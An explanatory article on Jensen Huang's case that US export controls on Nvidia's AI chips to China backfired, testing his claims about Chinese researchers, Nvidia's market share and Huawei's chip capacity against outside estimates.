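# Jensen Huang and Nvidia on selling AI chips to China and why they say export controls backfire

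## What do Huang and Nvidia argue, and which rules are they arguing against?

Nvidia is an American company that designs the processors that run much of the world's artificial intelligence. Jensen Huang founded it in 1993 with Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem to make graphics chips for computer games. He is still its chief executive, although he resigned in November 2026 and the board reinstated him later that month. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's strongest chips to China. Huang says the restrictions have failed, losing Nvidia its Chinese customers and pushing China to build up its own chip industry. He wants Washington to let Nvidia compete there. In a related dispute in August 2025, Nvidia refused to build in kill switches, which would let someone other than the owner disable its chips remotely.

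### The chips, the software and the Chinese rival

The dispute is over AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors that carry out the huge numbers of simultaneous calculations needed to train and run an AI model. Nvidia made graphics chips for games before it turned to AI. *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (ABC News, 2026) traces that turn to 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia's graphics chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph. Nvidia then moved its investment towards AI. It designs its accelerators, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

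Nvidia's recent generations of accelerators, from oldest to newest, are Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The two Hopper chips that matter most here are the H200, the stronger standard version, and the H20, which Nvidia weakened to meet the American rules for China.

Much of Nvidia's strength lies in software. A great deal of AI software depends on CUDA, the company's programming platform, which runs only on Nvidia chips. A developer who wants to switch to another maker has to adapt code and learn new tools. This extra work keeps customers with Nvidia, an effect known as lock-in. Huang described the company in these terms in December 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, where he defined a platform as "something that you build other things upon" (CSIS, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025).

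The main Chinese alternative comes from Huawei, a maker of telecoms equipment and phones that also designs a family of accelerators called Ascend.

### The American rules, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Most of the controls require a licence rather than ban exports outright, so their effect depends largely on how BIS treats applications. Under a "presumption of denial", an exporter should expect a refusal. Huang objects to the controls on finished chips. Separate controls cover the machines needed to make them.

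BIS issued the first of these chip controls on 7 October 2022, requiring licences for certain advanced chips bound for China. Nvidia responded by designing a processor that fell within the new limits. On 17 October 2023 BIS tightened the rules, extending them to more products and to more countries from which it feared chips would be diverted to prohibited buyers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the aim is to limit China's access to technologies that would modernise its military. From November 2023, companies headquartered in China also needed a US licence for advanced chips even if their data centres were outside China, in Malaysia for example. BIS restated this rule in May 2026, Quartz (2026) reported, amid questions about Chinese firms buying through subsidiaries abroad.

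In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. Huang had publicly opposed it, and some of his sharpest remarks from that month are about this rule rather than the China controls.

The administration was stricter with China itself. In April 2025 it required a licence to sell the H20 there, although Nvidia had cut down that chip to comply with the earlier rules. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), Huang estimated the damage at $5.5 billion in written-off inventory, $15 billion in lost sales and perhaps $3 billion in lost taxes. He added that Nvidia could not cut the chip down much further.

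The administration reversed the policy again within months. In August 2025 it granted licences for certain chips from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD, under an arrangement that would give the government 15% of the revenue. Ma (2025), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, notes that Chinese regulators reportedly told domestic companies not to buy the chips.

President Trump went further in December 2025 and said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The government collects this share as a tariff when Nvidia imports the chips from TSMC in Taiwan, before they go on to China. BIS set out the licensing terms in a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that applications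 for such chips moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review with strict conditions. The rule's text in the Federal Register caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to American users, forbids diverting foundry capacity from chips for American users, and requires the Chinese buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The newest rule, which BIS filed on 16 November 2026 and put into force three days later, covers remote use. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could rent time on one in a data centre abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule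 also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to American-owned buyers. Data centres already serving Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire (2026) expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of the year. The act would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. McGuire also expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment.

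American policy is no longer the only obstacle, because Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China but did not say why, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

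### Huang's argument, step by step

Huang has made much the same case since 2025, and three appearances show how it developed. In May 2025 he took questions from journalists at Computex, a trade show in Taipei, and Tom's Hardware published the transcript as *Export control was a failure* (2025). In October 2025 he spoke to the trading firm Citadel Securities. He gave the longest and most combative version in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Jensen Huang*.

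1. China has about half of the world's AI researchers and will build advanced AI whatever the United States does. Huang said this at Computex and gave the same share to Citadel Securities. By April 2026 researchers were only one item on a longer list. He now argued that abundant energy makes up for weaker chips, because AI work can be spread over many processors: a Chinese company can link four or ten times as many older ones and not worry about the electricity. When Patel put Huawei's Ascend 910C at a half to a third of the H200, Huang answered that the Chinese "use twice as many".

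2. It is better for America that those researchers build on Nvidia. The mechanism is a feedback loop, which Huang described to Stratechery in May 2025. The more Nvidia chips are in use, the more developers write for them; their software makes the chips more useful, and Nvidia sells more. At Computex his example was DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built its freely available model on Nvidia hardware, which he called "a gift to us". In October he told Citadel Securities that it was a mistake not to have Chinese researchers building on American technology. To Patel he spelled out the danger he had in mind. Chinese open models, which anyone can download, might in future be tuned to Huawei's chips first. Customers in the Middle East, Africa or Southeast Asia would then find that the models run best on Chinese hardware, and buy it.

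3. Without Nvidia, Chinese developers turn to "the second best" and so give its makers the customers they need to improve it. The phrase comes from Computex, where Huang added that the controls had given Chinese chip companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to move faster. At CSIS in December 2025 he offered a precedent in 5G, the mobile network standard. Huawei, which American policy had isolated, had a billion Chinese phone users to itself, grew large on them and then exported. In April 2026 he pointed to Huawei's record year and to the Chinese chip companies that had gone public.

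4. The controls therefore cost America revenue and influence without stopping Chinese AI. At Computex Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, and he called the controls "a failure". Five months later, in the Citadel Securities interview, the second figure was zero. By April 2026 he was telling Patel that the policy had "accelerated their chip industry", and he compared it with the decisions that, in his view, drove American telecoms manufacturers out of the world market. It was "not too late" to change course, he said.

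The 2025 versions of the argument are mostly about who sells to whom, but Patel pressed Huang on security. Days earlier, the AI company Anthropic had held back a model, Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding exploitable flaws in software. Patel argued that more chips would let a Chinese lab build a model that capable sooner and run many more copies of it. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity" of a kind that China already has in abundance. He proposed that American and Chinese researchers talk and try to agree on what not to use AI for, and said that this kind of research dialogue was "glaringly missing".

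Huang did not deny that sales would add to China's computing power. "Of course we're going to send them compute," he said. "So what?" When asked directly whether this was a potential drawback, he answered by describing the drawbacks of giving up the market.

Patel also found a tension in the case. Huang says that Nvidia will beat Huawei because its chips are much better, but also that China would do the same things without them. Huang saw no contradiction, because people who cannot get the better product take the one they can. Both claims can be true, since buyers can prefer Nvidia and still manage without it. But selling Nvidia's chips helps Chinese AI a good deal if they are far better for building AI, and Chinese developers have less reason to stay with Nvidia if the chips are only slightly better.

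Huang told Patel that Nvidia's chips are better "because it's easier to program", not because they provide more computing power. If so, Nvidia could keep Chinese developers loyal while adding little to what they can build. This argument is only partly convincing, because programming time is itself scarce at an AI laboratory, and Patel pointed out that the heads of Chinese AI companies say computing power is what they lack.

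### What he would hold back, and whom he is addressing

Huang does not ask for free trade in chips. "Nobody's advocating all or nothing", he told Patel, and he said that America should always have the best technology, the most of it, and first. Earlier, at CSIS, he said the United States should first keep sensitive technology from adversaries and see that American companies get "the best and first", and that Nvidia should then compete around the world. The January 2026 rule follows a similar principle by giving American customers priority and capping Chinese volumes. Most of the practical disagreement is about how far behind the newest generation a chip must be before China may have it, which the principle leaves open.

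His latest statement, written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, is milder. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) still argued that the world's AI infrastructure should rest on American technology and that America should get the most advanced chips first, but he did not repeat the charge that export controls had failed. He wrote that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is "to comply fully". He was writing during a scandal over chip smuggling, which may explain the tone.

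Nearly all of this is meant for Washington. Huang talks about American tax revenue, jobs and technical standards, which give Chinese companies no reason to buy from Nvidia. Nvidia offers those companies better chips that are easier to program. Huang presents lock-in to American officials as a national advantage, but it also gives Beijing a reason to want its own suppliers. He joked at CSIS that Nvidia might be the first company in history "banned on both sides". If so, he needs to persuade Beijing as well as Washington.

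Nvidia has money at stake, and Huang does not hide it. At Computex he guessed that the Chinese market would be worth $50 billion the following year. The same week, he gave Stratechery a figure of "about $50 billion a year" and compared it to the whole of Boeing. The Computex figure covered the entire market, including sales by Chinese suppliers, so it is not a forecast of Nvidia's own revenue. By October 2025, Ma reported, Nvidia assumed no business from China in its financial forecasts, and Huang called any that did come "a bonus".

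Huang makes Nvidia's commercial interest part of his argument, saying that foreign sales pay for the research that keeps America ahead. He also questioned the motive behind the controls, complaining to Patel that Washington was giving up a market "for the benefit of one company", apparently meaning Anthropic, whose chief executive supports them. Neither company's interest shows who is right, but Nvidia's is a reason to check the two numbers Huang relies on most, the half of the world's researchers and the fall from 95% of the market, against figures from sources that don't sell chips.

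## Are Huang's figures on Chinese researchers and Nvidia's market share right?

### Half of the world's AI researchers

Huang's figure of about half is nearly right for where the best AI researchers come from but too high for where they work. He words the claim loosely. Ma reported that in October 2025 Huang put about half of the world's AI researchers in China. At other times he has said that China "has" half of them, which could include a Chinese-born scientist in California, or that half of the world's AI developers are in China. Developers are a much larger group, which can include anyone who builds software with AI models, so a count of researchers cannot confirm that claim.

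The best-known head count is the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank that belonged to the Paulson Institute in Chicago. Its second edition covered researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's main meetings, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. MacroPolo defined origin as the country where a person earned their first degree. By that measure, 47% came from China and 18% from the United States, but 28% worked in China and 42% in the United States. Among roughly the top 2% of AI researchers, only about 12% worked in China.

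Of the same group of researchers, 47% studied in China and 28% worked there in 2022. Most of the difference is researchers who took jobs abroad after studying in China. The share working in China had risen from 11% in 2019, so the 2022 figure may well be too low for today. The tracker also covers only authors at one selective conference, who don't represent the whole field, since many engineers never publish.

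Paper counts are a broader and more recent measure. According to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), China produced 35.91% of the world's AI publications in 2025. The other major publishing countries in the study together produced 45.64%, down from 54.32% in 2021. But paper counts are a poor guide to the number of researchers. If half of all AI researchers did work in China and produced 36% of the papers, each would average a little over half as many papers as a researcher elsewhere (36 divided by 64). That could be true, for instance if Chinese companies publish less of their work, but the paper count gives no reason to assume it.

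Huang's argument depends on where researchers work, because he wants those in China to build on American hardware, and a Chinese graduate at an American laboratory can already do so. The relevant figures are therefore closer to a third than a half. His point still holds, because a country with a third of the field's researchers is big enough for its choice of chips to affect everyone else's. But losing those researchers would do less harm than he suggests.

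### From 95% to zero

Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was 95% at the start of the Biden administration in January 2021, 50% in May 2025 and zero in October 2025. In a 2026 interview with the Associated Press, quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), he dated the 95% slightly differently, to the time before the export controls, which began in October 2022.

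Two outside firms have published estimates for the later years. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) gives shipment figures for 2025 from IDC, a market research company. Suppliers shipped about 4 million AI accelerator cards in China, of which Nvidia shipped 2.2 million, or 55%, and Huawei 812,000. Chinese suppliers together had 41% and AMD 4%. Bernstein, a brokerage and research firm, put Nvidia's 2025 share lower, at about 40%, with Huawei at roughly the same level, according to ABC News. For 2026, it forecast about 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei.

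In IDC's next count, for the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% of China's AI-chip market and Huawei had 28%. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000.

| Figure | Period | Nvidia's share in China | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | early 2021 | 95% | not specified |
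| Huang | May 2025 | 50% | not specified |
| Huang | October 2025 | 0% | fits licensed AI chips |
| IDC, in Khaleej Times | 2025 | 55% | 2.2 million of about 4 million cards |
| Bernstein, in ABC News | 2025 | about 40% | estimate |
| IDC, in TechNode | first half of 2026 | 34% | 678,000 chips shipped |
| Bernstein, in ABC News | 2026 | about 8% | forecast |

If Nvidia's 678,000 chips were 34% of the market, as IDC reported, the whole market was about 2 million chips in six months. That is the same pace as in 2025, so Nvidia was losing sales in a market that had stopped growing by this measure. A 44% fall to 678,000 means that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025. That leaves about 1 million of the year's 2.2 million for the second half, if IDC counted the same products in both reports.

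Nvidia shipped roughly 530,000 fewer chips in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. Huawei's shipments rose by at most about 270,000, or about half of Nvidia's decline, from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025. Smaller Chinese companies took much of the rest. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. Cambricon's 5% share comes to about 100,000 chips in six months, compared with 116,000 in all of 2025.

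### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement may arise because one estimate counts chips and the other counts revenue. A chip count gives a cheap card the same weight as an expensive one. In a hypothetical market where one company sells 100 cards at $3,000 and another sells 50 at $15,000, the first has two-thirds of the unit sales but less than a third of the revenue. IDC's figures for 2025 show Nvidia shipping 2.7 chips for every one of Huawei's, while Bernstein puts the two companies level. If Bernstein measured revenue, both could be right only if the average Huawei chip brought in 2.7 times as much as the average Nvidia chip. That would suggest Nvidia's total included many cheap cards.

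Bernstein's forecast of an 8% share for 2026 is harder to reconcile with IDC's count, by which it was almost certainly too low. Even if Nvidia had shipped nothing after June, its 678,000 chips would be 8% of the year's market only if that market reached about 8.5 million chips, more than double the 2025 total. The forecast may still turn out close for revenue or for Nvidia's strongest chips.

The largest difference is between IDC's figures and Huang's claim that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is zero. Nvidia's accounts support Huang's claim. In the quarter to October 2025, the company reported about $50 million of H20 sales, less than a thousandth of its revenue. At an assumed $10,000 a chip, that would be 5,000 chips. IDC's figures imply about a million Nvidia chips in the second half of 2025, and no plausible price would explain the difference. IDC must be counting many Nvidia products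 other than newly licensed H20s.

According to the Chinese news site ifeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC did not say which products make up the 34% or whether they include the B200 and B300, two Blackwell chips that Washington does not let Nvidia sell to China. If they do, some of the chips counted were smuggled into China.

Licensed H200s can account for very little of the count for early 2026. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that his remark also covered Hong Kong.

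Gaming and workstation cards are a better candidate. Nvidia makes them for video games and professional graphics, but they can also run AI models, and some are weak enough to comply with the American rules. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* relays an October 2026 Financial Times report that Chinese technology companies had bought more than 1 million of these cards to make up for a shortage of AI computing power. If half of that million arrived between January and June, they would equal about three-quarters of the 678,000. But the 34% is a share of the data-centre market, and it is unclear whether IDC includes gaming cards that someone has put into a server. Some of the total could also be older stock, if server makers bought H20s before April 2025 and delivered them later.

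The location of the chips also complicates the count. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Washington allowed individual Chinese companies up to 100,000 H200s each, but most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland. A chip that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs in Malaysia counts as a sale to a Chinese customer but may not appear in a count of chips shipped to China. Nvidia's share could therefore be higher when measured by customer than by location.

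The estimates support Huang's claim that Nvidia has lost its dominance in China. His statement to Citadel Securities that the company was "100% out of China" fairly describes its licensed sales of AI accelerators, which fell almost to zero in late 2025. But by these estimates, it is wrong if applied to all the Nvidia chips doing AI work in the country.

Huang also presents Nvidia's fall from 95% to 50% and then to zero as a single decline, but the two drops probably measure different things. His 50% figure from May 2025 is close to IDC's 55% for the year. But on IDC's count, Nvidia shipped about a million more chips after June, which rules out a drop to zero by October. The 95% is harder to check because the IDC and Bernstein estimates cover only 2025 and 2026, but it is at least believable, since Khaleej Times also describes Nvidia's earlier position as dominant.

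### Who closed the market?

Huang blames Washington for the loss of the Chinese market, telling Citadel Securities in October 2025 that "whatever policy we implemented caused America to lose" it. He is largely right about the years up to the summer of 2025. Nvidia could not ship its best chips to China, and from April 2025 it could not ship the H20 either, however much Chinese companies wanted them.

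By the time he spoke, however, the United States had been granting licences again since August, and the obstacle was reportedly Chinese regulators. The Financial Times reported in September that China's internet regulator had ordered companies to stop testing and buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the American limits. The tiny H20 sales that autumn resulted from both governments' decisions.

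Beijing also steered demand toward Chinese suppliers. Khaleej Times reports that public spending on AI infrastructure surged in 2025, and that many local governments' projects came with implicit instructions to "buy Chinese".

The H200 is the clearest case, because the United States no longer banned its sale to China. The Trump administration allowed sales in January 2026 and approved 10 Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but half a year later hardly any chips had arrived. Chinese companies need their own government's approval to import even Nvidia chips that comply with American rules, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). James reported that Beijing admitted the first H200s only in August, under import licences that it granted case by case to ByteDance and Tencent.

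In November, about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, while several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kessler had said in July that very few had reached the mainland or Hong Kong, so most of this stock must have built up in under four months.

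Weak demand does not explain the pile. Rui Ma, founder of the research company Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press in June that Chinese buyers wanted more AI chips than they could get. The million gaming and workstation cards also point to a shortage, since companies with enough proper accelerators would have little reason to buy them. In 2026, Beijing's refusals kept out H200s that Chinese companies would probably have bought, while Washington still kept out the newer Blackwell chips, so both governments contributed to Nvidia's position. Huang could reply that the American controls turned Beijing against Nvidia, but sales figures cannot establish Beijing's motives.

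### The brief return of licensed sales

Nvidia's licensed business in China came back for one quarter, the three months to 25 October 2026, when it sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there, about 2% of its revenue. That was almost fifty times its H20 sales in the same quarter a year earlier. It was still well below what Huang had hoped for, since a year at that rate would bring in just under $10 billion, a fifth of the $50 billion he had described to Stratechery. The figure also can't include most of the chips in Hong Kong, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, far too little for an H200.

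When Colette Kress announced the unexplained halt on 17 November, she did not say whether it was permanent, but Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no licensed Hopper sales to China. Nvidia had a commercial reason to stop sending chips, since so many were already stuck in Hong Kong. The Chinese business magazine Caixin also judged, in *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), that the new management was clearly more cautious about China after Huang's departure. Both explanations fit the facts. If Caixin is right, part of this latest fall was Nvidia's own choice.

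Huang's reinstatement on 23 November partly tested that reading, and it did not bring a quick reversal. Two days later, AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) still described the shipments as stopped. On the day he returned, Washington added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba to its trade blacklist, along with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company at the centre of the smuggling scandal. The next day the Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, warned readers not to take his return as a sign that Washington would relax the controls, and urged China to become more self-reliant in chips.

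## Do export controls speed up China's own chips, and would sales slow them?

Huang's claim that the controls backfired is right only if Huawei is stronger now than it would have been had Nvidia kept selling freely, and nobody can observe how strong it would have been. Huawei's chip sales have grown since 2022, but they might have grown anyway, because companies everywhere wanted AI chips and Beijing was already paying for a domestic industry. His advice for today depends on a different comparison, between keeping the controls and resuming sales now. The answer could differ, since Chinese companies that have moved work to Huawei's chips may not move it back.

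How much Nvidia's sales would slow China's own chips depends a lot on whether Huawei is short of customers or chips. If it is short of customers, an Nvidia sale takes an order away from it. If it already sells all the chips it can make, an Nvidia sale mostly adds to China's computing power, and Huawei loses little.

### From a lost sale to a rival platform

Huang argues that orders from blocked buyers pay for better Huawei chips, that developers then write software for them, and that Chinese open models help sell the hardware abroad. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, considers the software stage plausible. Much of CUDA's lead came from AI companies that pushed Nvidia's chips to their limits and exposed the weak points. Chinese laboratories could do the same for CANN, Huawei's equivalent, and the controls give them a reason to. CANN is still years behind. DeepSeek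 tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

Huang's own evidence is Huawei's record year and the stock market listings of other Chinese chip companies. These show money flowing into the industry, but not how much of it the controls caused. Huawei also sells phones and telecoms equipment, so a record for the whole company is weak evidence about its Ascend chips. Investors might have bought shares in Chinese chip companies during an AI boom even without the controls.

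Restrictions on Huawei can't explain the losses of the American telecoms manufacturers he cited to Patel as a comparison, because those losses came years earlier. Lucent, once the largest of them, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola sold its network business to Nokia Siemens in 2011. Washington didn't put Huawei on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, until 2019.

Some people outside Nvidia share Huang's worry. An essay from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that if Huawei's chips come close to America's best, the large number of Huawei devices already in use abroad will encourage customers to build entirely on Huawei. It recommends selling China highly capable chips, though not the best, to weaken China's incentive to develop its own.

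### Would Chinese companies have stayed with Nvidia?

China wanted its own chips long before the 2022 export controls. The government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, and in 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan with targets for replacing foreign components. Huawei first released CANN, the software for programming its AI chips, in 2018. The controls may have sped up an effort that was already under way.

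Huang's side has a good reply. By his figures, Nvidia still held about 95% of the Chinese market after several years of these programmes. State money had produced an alternative, but most Chinese AI companies had not chosen it, and the controls gave them a reason to. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes a similar change among buyers of older, simpler chips. They reportedly buy Chinese chips partly to hedge against new controls, but also because the government presses them to and the local chips have improved. It is hard to say how much each reason matters.

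Patel doubted that sales would have kept customers loyal. He pointed out that Chinese companies came to dominate China's electric car and phone markets even though Tesla and Apple sold very good products there. Huang replied, "We are not a car", and argued that lock-in makes it much harder to switch chips than cars. He cited x86 and Arm, two processor designs that have lasted for decades because so much software depends on them.

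That answers the Tesla example better than the Apple one, since iPhone owners also have apps and habits that tie them to the product. Huawei's phones complicate both men's arguments. After the Entity List cut Huawei off from Google's services in 2019, it developed its own operating system. This supports Huang's view that a ban can create a competitor, but it also shows that a determined Chinese company can replace a software platform.

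Patel's other example was Anthropic, which runs its models on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Huang answered that this takes a lot of work, and that customers in poorer countries will want a model that runs well without it. He is probably right about small customers, but the largest AI companies can afford the work, and Patel said that five big cloud companies bring in 60% of Nvidia's revenue. Huawei is also making it easier to switch to its chips. Epoch AI notes that the Ascend 950 adds hardware support for the programming style CUDA is built on, and that Huawei has published many parts of CANN for developers to modify.

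So lock-in delays a change of supplier, and DeepSeek's failed training run suggests the delay can be long. If sales had continued, lock-in would probably have slowed the move to Huawei. It would have less effect if a government wants the switch and is willing to pay for it.

Huang answers that buyers without Nvidia's chips take what they can get. That explains why they accept Huawei's chips, but they also need to be able to get enough of them. In a related objection, the economist Noah Smith asks in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* (2026) why AI companies pay so much for Nvidia's chips if linking many older ones works just as well. Huang himself told Patel that Chinese researchers devise clever algorithms "because they're limited in compute".

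### How strong is Huawei?

Huawei designs chips well but has too few to sell. Its Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, is about half as fast at arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Analysts told ABC News that the 950 series is roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures. They may have meant memory speed, on which the 950DT comes much closer.

To compare total output, Epoch AI converts each company's chips into the number of H100s that could do the same arithmetic.

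| Epoch AI's estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's total computing power for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and weaker software probably makes the real gap wider. Huang replies that the Chinese "use twice as many" chips. A single data centre could make up for weaker chips this way by getting more from elsewhere, but China as a whole can't, because Huawei makes only a quarter as many chips as Nvidia.

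Huawei's sales in China can be converted into H200s in the same way. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2026. At Patel's ratio of a third to a half of an H200 each, they equal about 190,000 to 290,000 H200s. But Patel's ratio was for the Ascend 910C, and Huawei now sells a mixture of models. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 imply that the average Huawei chip equals 0.59 of an H100. An H200 has better memory than an H100 but the same computing speed, so in computing speed alone the 572,000 chips equal about 340,000 H200s.

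Huawei's newer chips are not always more powerful. McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that both versions of the 950 have less raw processing power than the older 910C, which may mean that Huawei struggles to manufacture the 910C in China.

When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped in its record year, Huang answered, "A ton. Millions." The published estimates for 2025 are all below one million. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected 200,000, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. IDC later counted about 812,000, so those earlier figures now look much too low. Counting dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, would bring the total closer to "millions", because each 910C contains two.

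China also didn't make all of those chips itself. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had got around the controls and stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC in Taiwan, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Huawei's growth in 2025 therefore came partly from leaks in the controls, and is weaker evidence of China's manufacturing ability than Huang suggests.

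### Controls on machines and memory

American policy restricts Huawei's supplies as well as Nvidia's sales, and Huang argues mainly about the sales. Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which uses what the industry calls a 7-nanometre process. Smaller numbers mean newer processes that fit more transistors into the same area. The most advanced processes use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China cannot buy. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, by Epoch AI's figures, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million.

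Huang told Patel that 7-nanometre chips are "essentially Hopper" and that China will move beyond them. But Nvidia last used a 7-nanometre process for the A100, released in 2020, before Hopper. Huang's point about design is stronger. He says Blackwell is 50 times better than Hopper, although its transistors improved by only about 75%. Huawei can also gain from better design, and Epoch AI thinks it competes best in large systems that link thousands of chips. But Nvidia is making the same kinds of improvement with better transistors, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

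SMIC also gets far fewer working dies from each silicon wafer than TSMC does, and its manufacturing is slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, compared with three months at TSMC for a similar process. Even so, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have enough capacity for Ascend, with 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

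The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, after Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. It estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 will use Chinese-made HBM, while half will use a different, slower kind of memory. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November. Huawei has not named the source of the HBM it ships.

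Rising prices are another sign of the same shortage. Huawei raised the indicated price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to Reuters sources cited in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Days later, Huawei said it would release the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, three quarters early and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

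Huawei isn't short of customers, so for now most Nvidia sales would go to Chinese companies that Huawei cannot supply. Those sales could still slow Huawei as Huang argues, because more competition would hold down the prices that help pay for its research and factories. The effect could also be larger towards 2030, when Chinese memory production should be much higher. But the Huawei exports that Huang warns about look distant. Abroad, Huawei's 950DT would have to compete with Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, at which it matched the B300 in memory speed per dollar. At $37,000, the 950DT offers little more than half as much.

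Whether the chip controls backfire therefore depends largely on the controls on chipmaking equipment. Blocking Nvidia gives Huawei a protected market, but shortages of machines and memory limit how much Huawei can sell there. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that Chinese factories could not make even their current output without foreign tools, and that Washington has done almost nothing to close the remaining gaps in the equipment controls. If so, the danger is in combining a strict ban on Nvidia's chips with loose controls on machines, which would give Huawei both customers and the means to supply them.

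### What happened after earlier controls

Economists' studies of several earlier American restrictions give Huang some support. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the study closest to his claim, examines a 2007 rule on exports to China of products with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 before the final version. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

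Imports of the controlled products from America fell by 89.5%. Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms raised research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled products more than quadrupled their patent applications in the related technologies. Huawei is in a similar position to those suppliers, with the large difference that its own access to machines and memory is also restricted.

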